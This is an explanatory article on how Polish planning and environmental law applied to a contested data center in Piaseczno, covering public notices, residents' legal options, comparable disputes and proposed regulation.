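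If a plot has no local plan, the developer can ask the mayor for an individual decision on what can be built there. Neighbors can be parties to that case, but there is no general consultation.

The zoning plan for the data center site in Kajetany, a village west of Piaseczno, dates from October 2012 and sets the plot aside for "services". Such plans can stay in force for decades, and the developer applied twelve years later. A resident who read the draft in 2012 would have had little reason to expect a data center.

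#### The environmental decision

Officials examine noise, exhaust and water at the next stage, under the Act of 3 October 2008 on environmental information, public participation and impact assessments. The mayor usually makes the decision, but the regional environmental director makes it for some kinds of project.

A government regulation lists the projects that need such a decision, in two groups. Projects with the greatest expected impact always need a full assessment. For the rest, the mayor decides whether one is necessary after asking the regional environmental director, the sanitary inspectorate and the state water authority for their opinions. This check is called screening, and Polish authorities waive the assessment for most of the projects they screen.

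A waiver of the full assessment also removes the public's chance to comment, so only the parties to the case have a right to be heard. In a full assessment, the developer submits an impact report, the authority announces the case, and anyone has 30 days to respond. The authority must then explain how it dealt with the comments.

Article 74 of the act defines the parties as the applicant and the owners of land on the site or within 100 meters of its boundary. Owners further away qualify if the project would break environmental standards on their plots or significantly restrict how they can use them. The owner of the house 35 meters from the site on Energetyczna Street therefore had a right to take part. An owner 300 meters away normally would not have that right, and a tenant would not have it at any distance.

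If a case has more than ten parties, the authority informs them by public notice instead of by letter. The regional environmental authority in Warsaw (RDOŚ) did this in a case about a road to a state data center, citing article 74 and article 49 of the administrative code. Under article 49, a posting in the public information bulletin is enough, and the law treats all parties as informed 14 days later.

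A data center in a suburb can easily have more than ten neighbors, in which case the authority would not write to any of them individually. If the Piaseczno plot were square, the 100-meter strip around it would cover about 11.7 hectares. A quarter of that strip would fit 36 houses on plots of 800 square meters. Neighbors are therefore more likely to get a letter about a data center in an empty field than about one next to a housing estate, even though the one by the estate would affect more people.

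After making its decision, the authority must also tell the general public, whether or not there was a full assessment. The 2008 act requires it to post an announcement in the bulletin, at its own office and near the site, and to keep the text of the decision in the bulletin for 14 days. For example, RDOŚ w Warszawie published its *Obwieszczenie* (2025) on 24 June 2025, a day after issuing a decision on a road to the planned state data center at Kręczki Kaputy.

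#### The building permit

The county head, or *starosta*, issues the building permit. County officials check the design against the local plan and the environmental decision. If the design complies and the documents are complete, the starosta has to grant the permit, even if neighbors object.

Only the investor and the owners of land in the building's "area of influence" are parties to the building permit proceedings. Since 2020, this area has meant land where the new building would legally restrict construction. Neighbors who can hear the fans at home may still be outside it, so an owner who was a party to the environmental decision can be excluded from the permit proceedings. The public can comment only in the rare cases when the authorities order a second environmental assessment.

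Applications and permits appear in a national online register that anyone can search. The investor must also put up a board at the site with the details of the works, including the permit number.

### Sien Real's permits

Oladimeji dates the "planning approval" to 2024, but Poland has no single permit of that name, so it is hard to tell which of these stages the term refers to. It probably refers to the environmental decision, which comes before the building permit and deals with the generators and tanks listed in the same summary. It could also refer to a permit for part of the site.

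Sien Real probably had a building permit for at least some of the works by 11 August 2026, when Money.pl reported that preparations had begun. Under Polish building law, leveling the ground or setting up the site counts as starting construction, and is allowed only on land covered by a permit or, for simpler works, a notification to the authorities. The preparations could instead have been demolition or the removal of polluted soil, which follow other rules and are plausible at an old factory. The forecast in Oladimeji's summary that construction would begin in 2027 doesn't mean the permit was still undecided in August 2026.

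The mayor of Piaseczno most likely issued the environmental decision, since the mayor is usually the responsible authority by law and the municipality posted the notices in its own bulletin. If so, the residents who blame the town hall are blaming the office that made the decision. The county, which would have issued the building permit, has drawn much less criticism.

#### Was there a full assessment?

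The project belongs to the screened group for at least two reasons. Rzeczpospolita's *Centra danych rosną w Polsce. Inwestycje budzą protesty i pytania o przepisy* (2026) reports that the 1,280 cubic meters of diesel will be stored in underground tanks, and underground fuel storage is on the government's list. The generators also exceed the threshold of 25 megawatts of fuel input. They would make a full assessment compulsory only at 300 megawatts, and they may fall just short of that, so the mayor could probably choose whether to require one.

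The full assessment was probably waived. Iwona Omelańczuk told Sawka that there had been no consultation, and a full assessment would have included 30 days for comments. But she may have missed that period, as she and her neighbors missed the other notices. The acoustic analysis doesn't prove that a full assessment took place, because developers often attach one to the shorter project description they submit for screening.

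The opening lines of the decision would show whether the authority required an assessment. The decision would also contain the conditions for the project and a summary of the three other bodies' opinions. The press has quoted the list of equipment but not these parts, so it is unknown whether any of the three bodies asked for a full assessment, or whether the mayor set conditions on noise and generator tests. The 2008 act gives everyone access to environmental information, so anyone can ask the municipality for a copy without giving a reason and should normally receive it within a month.

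### Did the officials follow the law?

Officials told the September meeting that they had followed the procedure, and a deputy mayor said that everything had been in the bulletin. If the town hall waived the assessment, publishing notices there would have met most of its duty to give notice. In that case, it could lawfully notify the parties through the bulletin alone, and it did not have to notify other residents until it had made the decision.

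After that, the municipality could not rely on the bulletin alone. It also had to announce the decision near the site and, if it carried out a full assessment, post a notice there before the comment period. According to Super Express, officials said the information had appeared in the bulletin "among other places", but the newspaper doesn't name the others. None of the residents in the press reports remembers a notice on the street before the fence went up. That is weak evidence that none was posted, since people can overlook notices, and the customary place for announcements may be some way from the site. Authorities usually record when they put up and take down each notice, so the case file should show whether the municipality posted one.

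The wording was probably lawful. No Polish rule requires officials to use the words "data center", and their description was not false. But the administrative code requires them to inform parties properly and to act in a way that inspires trust. A lawyer could argue that an obscure title breaches these duties, though the argument would be stronger if the documents had also hidden the buildings' purpose. From Oladimeji's summary, it seems the documents openly listed the generators, fuel tanks and rainwater tank.

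On the available evidence, the officials probably followed the law, or at least nobody has publicly identified a provision they broke. That judgment would change if no notice was posted at the site, or if the project belonged in the group for which assessment is compulsory.

### Could people have understood the notice?

The bulletin entry, as Sawka quotes it, described a "center for electronic commerce services and data processing services". Sawka thinks nobody could be expected to recognize this as a huge server farm with cooling equipment. That is nearly right, but an engineer or a planning lawyer would probably have understood, because the entry contained all the parts of the official Polish term for a data center, *centrum przetwarzania danych* (literally "data processing center").

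Other readers would have seen electronic commerce first and might have imagined an online shop's office or a parcel warehouse. The two words for "data processing" came at the end, far from the word "center". Searching the bulletin for the exact official term, for "data center" or for the everyday word *serwerownia* would not have turned up the entry.

Sien Real may have chosen the Piaseczno title to show that the project was a permitted use of the land, rather than to hide the data center, though the notice was confusing either way. The title uses the word "services" twice. In Kajetany, where the local plan allows services, the decision stresses that the data center will have a "service function".

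Piaseczno's officials could have asked Sien Real for a plainer project title, or added one of their own in brackets, instead of accepting the original. When Poland's state research institute NASK applied for an environmental decision on the data center at Księżowola, it twice corrected its application before the ruling, and the corrections included the project's name, according to the document on gov.pl.

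Notices are also hard to read because they usually identify land by plot numbers from the land register. For example, the title page of the 2022 impact report by Dadlez and colleagues for the planned data center in Sękocin Stary lists 23 plot numbers and no street. A free government map shows where such plots are, but people would look them up only if they already suspected that the project was near their home.

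#### Who reads the bulletin?

Grzegorz Rudowski, one of the protest organizers, asked Sawka who would look through the bulletin in their free time. Few people do, and the site is a poor way to warn residents because they have to know there is something to look for. It works well as an archive for people who already have a question, as the neighbors did once the fence was up.

A resident who checked the bulletin every week and opened each notice about construction could have learned of the project in time. This is a lot to ask, particularly of the owners closest to the site, whose right to take part depended on reading a notice within a short period. The law did not require the town hall to send them a letter, even though they had the strongest legal position of any residents.

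The notice left out information people needed. A useful one would have named the street and described four buildings with servers, 49 diesel generators and 112 cooling units running day and night. It would also have stated the deadline for comments and who could submit them. The municipality could legally have put this on its home page, mailed a leaflet to nearby streets or held a meeting before deciding. A meeting might not have changed the outcome, but the company would have heard the questions about water and noise before construction began.

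Kasprzak describes residents' trust in the local authorities as limited, and how they learned of the project probably reduced it further. At the September meeting, people kept asking why they had heard about the project only when everything was practically settled.

### The Kajetany decision

The 2025 decision by Wójt Gminy Nadarzyn, the head of the municipality that includes Kajetany, gives a detailed picture of how screening works for a data center. The developer, FR Investment Poland, plans a smaller complex than Sien Real's, on 1.94 hectares, with eight generators of 2.2 megawatts each and about 300 cubic meters of diesel in 12 underground tanks. The procedure took seven months:

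| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2024 | The developer applies |
| 21 January 2025 | The municipality asks three bodies for their opinions |
| 28 January | The sanitary inspector sees no need for a full assessment |
| 13 February | The water authority asks the municipality to justify the project's classification |
| 7 March | The regional environmental director sees no need for an assessment but asks for conditions |
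| 26 May | The water authority agrees, also with conditions |
| 18 July | The municipality waives the assessment and issues the decision |

None of the parties submitted comments. The title clearly identified the project as a "data processing center", but the neighboring plots were mostly undeveloped or industrial, so few of the people entitled to comment lived beside the site. Residents of Kajetany nevertheless protested over a data center in 2026.

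#### What the 39 conditions cover

The municipality set 39 conditions, mostly about soil, water and wildlife during construction. Workers have to clean the wheels of vehicles leaving the site and help trapped animals escape. Outdoor lamps must give a warm light and send almost none of it upwards. Once the data center is running, its fuel tanks need leak detection between their double walls, and a flow regulator must limit the rainwater entering a nearby ditch to 30 liters a second.

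None of the 39 conditions sets a noise level, limits the hours for testing generators or caps water use. The operator may take water from the mains on terms agreed with the network's owner. A similar condition in Piaseczno would leave the water utility to decide on the 286 cubic meters. The general noise limits still apply in Kajetany, and the layout should help, because the cooling equipment will be on a platform between two blocks of server halls. But the conditions include no separate noise commitment that neighbors could hold the operator to.

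#### Why Kajetany was screened at all

The underground fuel tanks are the only reason the decision gives for the screening. The regulation does not list data centers, so the authorities look for listed equipment inside them.

The generators should have been a second reason. Together they can produce 17.6 megawatts of electricity, which at 40 percent efficiency requires 44 megawatts of fuel input, above the 25-megawatt threshold. The climate ministry explained that the threshold also covers emergency engines only in July 2026, a year after the decision. Counting the generators would have left Kajetany in the same group, so the municipality could still have waived the assessment, but it might have examined the exhaust more closely.

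Piaseczno has six times as many generators as Kajetany and more than four times as much diesel, and homes are closer. The waiver in Kajetany is therefore a poor argument for one in Piaseczno. For Sękocin Stary, also near Warsaw, a developer prepared a full 95-page study for this kind of building. The law allows both a waiver and a full study.

### The other plans in the municipality

Sien Real's project is one of at least three planned data centers in the municipality of Piaseczno. The company LF1 applied to build a second in the village of Bobrowiec. Super Express reported that the procedure began in 2023 and that LF1 received its environmental decision in July 2025. The third would be on Okulickiego Street in the town, and may be the one Anna Rzewnicka meant when she said another data center was planned nearby.

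Most people in Bobrowiec who spoke to the newspaper in September 2026 had never heard of LF1's project, and some didn't know what a data center was. One neighbor assumed it was only electronics and wouldn't make any noise. Hubert, 30, who runs a riding club where children also come for therapy with horses, feared what it would do to the club and the deer, hares and owls nearby. LF1 may have put the plan aside, since the newspaper described it partly in the past tense, but in late September Interia Biznes named it as one of the two projects residents were protesting.

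The Bobrowiec case helps test the argument about wording. Super Express describes LF1's application as one for a "data processing center", the usual official term. If the notices used the same term, the title was clear to anyone who knew it, yet most of the neighbors missed the project for two years. The newspaper's interviews were informal and may not represent the village. But together with the silence of the parties in Kajetany, they suggest that better wording in the bulletin would have helped only a few people in Piaseczno, and that letters or leaflets would have made more difference.

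The order of the decisions also matters, because an authority that screens a project has to consider its combined effects with others that already exist or have an environmental decision. The first data center in an area therefore gets its approval without regard to a second that is still being planned. The officials who rule on the second should count the noise of the first, but by then they can impose conditions only on the second. Neighbors who don't know about either project can't check whether anyone has added up the noise from both.

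### Why the law keeps producing these disputes

Tomasz Ciechomski of the Association of Active Neighbors, which took part in the November protest outside parliament, told Rzeczpospolita that data centers can be built on land designated for services if they are classified as office buildings, warehouses or telecommunications infrastructure. He added that people usually learn what is being built only when construction begins.

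The word "services" in a local plan can cover a hairdresser, a clinic or a data center, so a council that adopts such a plan gives up much of its control over which of these gets built. The mayor can't refuse an environmental decision just because residents dislike the project, and the county has to grant a permit for a design that complies. Residents of Reguły, where a developer wants to build one of the largest data center campuses in Central and Eastern Europe, made the same complaint to Starkowski.

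Councils have a reason to write broad plans. A 2012 plan that named each permitted trade could not have covered every business that might want a plot in 2024. But a council can limit effects without predicting the business, by restricting the height of buildings, requiring a strip of trees beside houses, or banning projects that need an environmental decision. Some Polish plans already ban such projects. However, a new plan takes a year or more to prepare, and a developer who already has a valid permit can generally keep building.

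Because the environmental regulation doesn't list data centers, officials may also treat the same halls as industry, storage or services, each with a different size threshold for screening. Even developers and their consultants vary the description. In the Sękocin Stary report, the project is described as a data center on the title page but as an industrial, warehouse and service complex in a heading inside. The heading may be left over from an earlier document, but a neighbor who saw only that page could think the report was about a different project.

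#### The sign in Mory

In Mory, where the Dutch company Switch Datacenters is building, reporters from Rzeczpospolita found a yellow board announcing a "switching transformer station" with accompanying infrastructure. Behind the fence, they saw a fairly tall building with several halls, some containing what looked like transformers, and plenty of room for other equipment. The board may be accurate if the permit it refers to covers only the power supply, but a passerby would not learn from it that a data center was coming. The 2008 act treats works that depend on each other technically as one project, so a separate permit should not keep the power supply out of the environmental assessment, but no similar rule applies to the boards.

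Officials don't always answer questions about how a project was approved. Adam Luboński, a member of parliament, wrote to the provincial governor to ask whether the Mory project had gone through the full environmental procedure and whether the neighbors had taken part. A law firm representing the developer replied that the regional environmental director had issued a positive decision after obtaining all the necessary opinions, which could describe either a full assessment or a waiver. In April 2026, Luboński asked the governor why he hadn't answered himself and whether he had checked the lawyers' claims. Luboński had received no reply by 20 November.

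If a member of parliament can't get a direct answer about a data center, residents have even less reason to rely on officials to inform them. Luboński supports building data centers but told the newspaper that nobody should pretend they are just office equipment. The development ministry is working on new rules. A separate category for data centers in local plans and the environmental regulation would give neighbors a term to search for, but they would still need to know where to search.

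## What could still stop or change the project

Sien Real appears to hold an environmental decision and at least one building permit, so its opponents would have to overturn an existing decision or influence those that officials have yet to make. Sawka treats the construction as settled and is probably right that it won't be cancelled outright, but the project's conditions and details are easier to change.

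Polish law provides two ways to challenge a final decision: reopening, in which the authority hears the case again because of a flaw in the procedure, and annulment, in which a higher authority declares the decision invalid from the start because of a serious legal error. The table applies if the mayor issued the environmental decision and nobody appealed at the time.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit |
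|---|---|---|
| Reopen the environmental decision | Normally the mayor | One month after the neighbor learns of it, and within five years of the decision |
| Annul the environmental decision | The local government appeals board | Ten years |
| Reopen the building permit | The county head | One month after the neighbor learns of it, and within five years of the permit |
| Annul the building permit | The provincial governor | Five years |
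| Change the water connection terms | The water utility | Best before it signs a supply contract |
| Enforce the noise limits | The county head and the environmental inspectorate | None, but only after opening |

### The environmental decision

Magdalena Potocka of Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno told WP Finanse that the owners of the first row of houses on Energetyczna Street were not recognized as parties to the environmental proceedings. If she is right, their exclusion is the residents' best legal argument. Owners within 100 meters of a site are parties by law, and the nearest house is about 35 meters away. A party who missed the proceedings through no fault of their own can ask the authority to reopen them.

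The owners may simply have missed a public notice. Potocka said the municipality had put information about the case in the public information bulletin. The law allows notification by public notice when a case has more than ten parties. If the municipality counted the owners as parties and notified them this way, they had legal notice even if they never read it. The developer had to attach a map of the 100-meter zone to its application, so the case file should show whether the first row of houses was inside the zone.

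The one-month deadline is a bigger problem. Courts generally count it from the day a neighbor learned that the decision existed, even if they had not read it. Someone who found the documents in mid-August 2026 had until mid-September, about when the first demonstration took place. The protesters were still raising money for legal help on 21 September. No press report up to the end of November mentions an application to reopen the case, though a neighbor may have filed one without publicity. An owner who learned of the decision later has a later deadline, but after so much publicity they would have trouble proving the date. An association can't apply on the owners' behalf, because only a party can use this ground.

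Even if the neighbors' application succeeds, it might not stop or change the data center. If a new decision could only repeat the old one, the authority leaves the old one in force and only declares it unlawful. The neighbors would therefore need an argument about substance as well as procedure, for example that the noise analysis left out the most exposed bedroom.

#### Annulment and the 300-megawatt question

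Annulment allows more time but has a stricter test. The usual ground is a "gross" breach, which courts take to mean an obvious conflict with a clear rule. Courts normally treat leaving out a party as a reason to reopen a case rather than annul the decision.

The backup generators might provide a better argument, because their combined fuel input may slightly exceed the 300 megawatts at which a full assessment becomes compulsory. If the town hall waived a legally required assessment, the appeals board would have a serious reason to annul the decision.

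Sien Real would have a good counterargument, though, that nobody can grossly breach a rule whose meaning was uncertain, because the climate ministry explained only in July 2026 that emergency engines count towards the threshold. The residents' argument also depends on a generator data sheet that neither side has published. Residents should get the data sheet and the decision before paying a lawyer to argue the point.

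If the environmental decision were overturned, the building permit would lose its legal basis, and the neighbors who are parties to the permit case could ask the county to reopen it. Work wouldn't stop automatically, but after reopening the case, the county could separately suspend the permit if it thought the permit would probably be overturned.

### The building permit

A party has 14 days after receiving a building permit to appeal to the provincial governor. Owners whom the county left out can ask it to reopen the case, but they must first show that they should have been parties because their land is in the building's "area of influence". That area depends on whether the building restricts what can be built on nearby land, not on noise. A three-storey hall more than 35 meters away would seldom prevent a neighbor from building anything, so an owner might have a stronger case based on the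 required distances from the fuel tanks.

Anyone who read the permit details on the board on the fence in August will also find it hard to claim that they first learned of the permit in October.

Money may be an even greater obstacle for the project's opponents. A court can suspend a permit while it hears a case, but building law lets it demand a deposit from the people who sued, to cover the developer's losses if their case fails. If Sien Real had 200 million złoty tied up in the project at 6 percent interest, a year's delay would cost it 12 million złoty in interest alone. A neighborhood fundraiser is unlikely to cover a deposit that large.

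Without a suspension, construction would probably finish before the lawsuit does. A case can easily spend a year in the regional administrative court and longer in the Supreme Administrative Court, while the complex is due to be finished in 2029. If a court overturns a permit after construction, building inspectors usually look for changes that would make the building legal, and treat demolition as a last resort.

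### Decisions that officials may still have to make

Residents may have a better chance of stopping or changing the project through future permits than through those already issued. The eventual tenant may want different cooling, more power or another layout. A substantial departure from the approved design needs an amended building permit, and a change with significant environmental effects may need a new environmental decision. The county may also not have issued permits for all four buildings yet, since the main construction isn't due to start until 2027.

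The backup generators probably need an integrated permit too. Starkowski's *Hiperskalowe centra danych czekają na regulację* mentions this permit among the procedures that larger data centers may face. Based on the reported figures, the county head would issue it.

The authority has to let the public comment before it issues an integrated permit for a new installation, and the operator can't lawfully run the installation without the permit. Anyone can comment, including tenants and people who live 300 meters away. Residents could ask for limits on test hours, a ban on testing on smoggy days, and noise conditions for the site. They couldn't expect a refusal if the engines met the legal standards. Nobody has reported whether Sien Real has applied for the permit or believes it needs one. Residents could ask the county now and watch for the notice, which will probably appear in a public information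 bulletin again.

### The water connection

The water utility sets the connection terms. The law requires it to connect a customer who meets its conditions if it has the technical capacity. A developer who is refused can take the dispute to the state water authority. Neighbors are not parties to this arrangement and can't appeal it.

The residents' petition for a review of the network is useful because of the test of technical capacity. Nobody has reported a result, but if the review found that the mains couldn't deliver 286 cubic meters a day without lowering the pressure in Józefosław, the utility would have a lawful reason to demand a storage tank or a lower hourly flow, or to refuse until it had laid bigger pipes. If the review found enough capacity, the utility would have few lawful grounds to refuse.

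Connection terms are valid for two years. If Sien Real obtained its terms around the time of the 2024 approval and has not used them, it may need new ones. The utility is a municipal company, so the mayor and council can press it to publish and explain the terms, but they can't properly tell it to turn away a customer it can serve.

Sien Real could settle much of this itself. In Mory, the developer's lawyers have said that the cooling system will not use drinking water, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Centra danych rosną a przepisy nie nadążają za inwestycjami* (2026). A similar promise from Sien Real would give residents far less to fear from a heat wave, especially if the utility wrote it into the contract.

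### Noise after the opening

Noise limits become enforceable only once the data center's fans are running. Residents can then ask for an official measurement at any time, and a reading above the limit can lead to a binding noise level and fines. Enforcement can't stop the project, but it can force the operator to slow the fans, build screens or replace machines.

Owners can also sue under the civil code, which forbids a landowner to disturb neighboring properties beyond an "average measure". The court considers what the properties are for and what is normal in the area. It can order an operator to reduce a disturbance even if the noise is within the official limits, and owners can sue at any time while the disturbance lasts. Sien Real would point to the street's industrial past, and the owners would reply that a picture-tube factory that closed long ago is weak evidence of what is normal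 there now. Such a case would need good recordings from before and after the data center's opening.

### The petition, the appeal and the fundraiser

The petition to dismiss a deputy mayor is not binding. In Poland, the mayor appoints deputies and can dismiss them at any time. The town hall has to answer a petition within three months but may refuse it. Nobody has reported a dismissal since the protesters began collecting signatures in September.

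Residents could force a vote on the mayor instead. A recall referendum requires signatures from ten percent of the municipality's voters, perhaps 6,000 to 7,000 people. The result counts only if at least three fifths as many people vote as did when the mayor was elected. A recalled mayor's deputies also lose their posts. However, Sien Real's permits would remain valid, and a new mayor could not withdraw them just because voters disliked the project. A recall would punish the town hall for how it handled the notices and might make the next administration more open. That may be enough for some of the people shouting "Resign!"

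The appeal to Prime Minister Donald Tusk could affect the permits only indirectly, because a prime minister can't cancel a municipal decision or a building permit. Tusk could ask the governor, Mariusz Frankowski, who represents the government in the province, to examine the building permit. Frankowski can do so without a complaint from a neighbor, but he would have to find a gross breach of the law to cancel it. His response to concerns about the Mory data center is not encouraging, since he left a member of parliament's questions about it unanswered for more than half a year.

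The Zrzutka.pl fundraiser could matter more than either. Court fees in such cases are usually a few hundred złoty, so most of the money would go on lawyers and experts. It may be better spent on an acoustic engineer to check the developer's noise model than on a late attempt to reopen the environmental case, because the engineer's findings would help in talks with Sien Real, in any integrated permit proceedings and in a later nuisance claim.

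### What other protests have achieved

#### In Poland

Among similar Polish disputes, Rzeczpospolita reported a concession only in Reguły, west of Warsaw. Residents have been fighting the project there for four years, according to Super Express. Starkowski describes plans for a large building with a fuel store 30 meters from family houses, and 3,600 cubic meters of diesel, nearly three times the amount in Piaseczno. When he sent the residents' publications to the developer, Hillwood, in 2025, the company called them inaccurate and declined to discuss them. By September 2026, it had made a preliminary commitment to move the buildings farther from the houses.

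The residents' persistence probably helped, although Hillwood may have had its own reasons for the change. Hillwood could also change its layout relatively cheaply because it was still in the permit process, whereas Sien Real would have to redo an approved design on a small plot. Hillwood's promise will be much more reliable once it appears in drawings that an authority has approved.

The other protests have no reported results:

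- In Kajetany, Gmina Nadarzyn (2025) had already issued its environmental decision without a full assessment when people protested in 2026.
- In Nowa Wieś, in the municipality of Dobre, residents have protested, but there is no report that the developer changed or dropped its plans.
- In Bielsko-Biała and in Domiechowice, near Bełchatów, people took to the streets in the summer of 2026, so any changes may simply not have had time to emerge.

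This sample is too small to estimate the odds. It also favors disputes that reporters know about, since a developer who quietly gives up after a few angry letters doesn't make the news.

#### Abroad

Protesters have stopped many foreign projects before approval. Fortune (2026) describes an American town where messages to the council were "999 to one against" a data center that would have paid for half the city's budget. The mayor said anyone who voted for it would have lost office, and the council never approved it. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a much larger campus was on hold in January 2026 while opponents challenged the city's environmental review. A council can respond to voters before it approves a project, but in Piaseczno the equivalent decisions have already been made, and Polish law would not have let the mayor refuse a compliant project for being unpopular.

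Moratoriums also mainly affect future projects. New York's legislature passed a one-year freeze on data center construction on 4 June 2026, according to Food & Water Watch's *How to Stop a Data Center Near You* (2026), a guide by an American campaign group. The bill still needed the governor's signature when the group announced the vote. The Dutch government has restricted data centers above 70 megawatts to designated areas since a dispute over a site that Meta, the owner of Facebook, wanted in Zeewolde. Meta dropped that project in 2022. The town council had already approved the land-use plan, but Meta still needed land that belonged to the state, whereas Sien Real already has its plot.

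Courts have occasionally reversed data center approvals. In August 2025, a judge in Prince William County, Virginia, struck down the rezoning for a vast data center complex because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. The developers appealed. In Chile, an environmental court partly reversed Google's permit for a data center in Santiago in 2024 and told the authorities to consider the effect of climate change on the water supply. Google then said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

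These two cases are closer to Piaseczno because the opponents challenged decisions that the authorities had already made, one over notice and the other over water. But in both places the main buildings did not yet exist. In the Chilean case, Google agreed to change the cooling but kept the site, which suggests what a realistic success might look like. The main lesson for the Piaseczno residents is that each month of construction makes a court or an authority less willing to disrupt the project and makes a redesign more expensive.

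### The demonstration outside parliament

The dispute had become national by Friday, 6 November 2026, when opponents of data centers gathered outside parliament at 4 p.m. Rzeczpospolita reported that they chanted "Power for people, not for bots!" According to an event description quoted by WP Finanse, the protest was part of a European campaign called Stop Dirty Data Centers.

The demonstrators wanted a halt to permits for large new data centers and a law to protect residents, the environment and jobs. They also asked the government to look at building permits already issued, according to Super Express. Only this last demand could directly affect the existing permits for Energetyczna Street. A halt to new permits would do more for people near Okulickiego Street and in Bobrowiec, where LF1 has an environmental decision but no reported building permit.

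The government could order a review without a new law because governors can already examine permits. But to annul a permit, they would have to apply the same strict test as in a case brought by a neighbor. A national review would therefore be most useful for finding out how many authorities overlooked backup generators when deciding whether to require an assessment.

### The law in preparation

The development ministry is working on new rules, but they may not give the protesters what they want. Rzeczpospolita describes the work as an attempt to put the law in order and speed up investment. Faster permits could leave neighbors with even less time to react.

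Polish politicians disagree on how to regulate data centers. Adam Luboński, the member of parliament who asked about Mory, thinks consultation with local communities is necessary. Bartłomiej Pejo, who chairs the parliamentary committee on digital affairs, told Starkowski that he wanted a simplified path for strategic projects and incentives instead of environmental orders. The digital ministry told the same magazine that existing rules need additions on energy efficiency, environmental effects and natural resources. It added that several ministries would have to work together on this, which usually takes a while.

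Tomasz Ciechomski, president of the Association of Active Neighbors, wants special zones, away from housing and close to major power lines, for data centers above 50 megawatts or 10 hectares. The Piaseczno data center might fall outside that rule, because its plot covers only 4.5 hectares and estimates of its IT load based on the generators range from 18 to 74 megawatts. A rule based on distance from housing would suit Energetyczna Street better, because a medium-sized data center beside a house can disturb the homeowner more than a huge one in a field.

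The association's proposed limit on water use, 0.2 liters for each kilowatt-hour used by the computers, might not help much either. A 50-megawatt site that took 286 cubic meters every day would slightly exceed the limit, at 0.24 liters per kilowatt-hour. If it needed that much on only 30 hot days a year, it would easily meet the limit. The proposed ban on using drinking water for cooling would affect Sien Real more, if its design uses evaporation at all.

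#### The gigafactory bid

The government also has a reason not to frighten investors. It wants Poland to host one of the AI gigafactories the European Union plans to support, and it made an early bid with the Baltic states. The EU expects each gigafactory to have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, so one would need far more power than most data centers around Warsaw.

Rzeczpospolita sees a serious risk that the gigafactory will meet the same resistance as the smaller projects. AI companies told the newspaper anonymously that local opposition was growing and could slow investment, as it had in countries with moratoriums. Shortly before the November demonstration, Piotr Kowalski, who heads the Polish data center association, told a parliamentary group that online banking, telemedicine and public e-services depend on data centers.

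A government that is courting investors is unlikely to cancel valid permits. But for its bid it also needs a site where people will accept a gigafactory, so it has an interest in showing that developers consult neighbors and build away from homes. The protesters may therefore have more influence over how future data centers are approved than over this one.

#### Would new rules apply to Piaseczno?

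A new planning law would probably not affect a building permit that Sien Real already holds. The Polish constitution protects rights that people and companies have already acquired, and new planning rules usually let projects with valid permits continue. Parliament could try to withdraw permits for a strong public reason, but it would face a constitutional challenge and claims for compensation.

Parliament could require existing data centers to report their water use, measure noise continuously or fit cleaner generators, normally after a transition period. Such rules could apply to the Piaseczno data center even after 2029. Rules on location or distance from homes could affect it only if Sien Real still needed a permit for one of the later buildings or a major design change when the rules came into force, and if the transitional provisions did not exempt pending applications.
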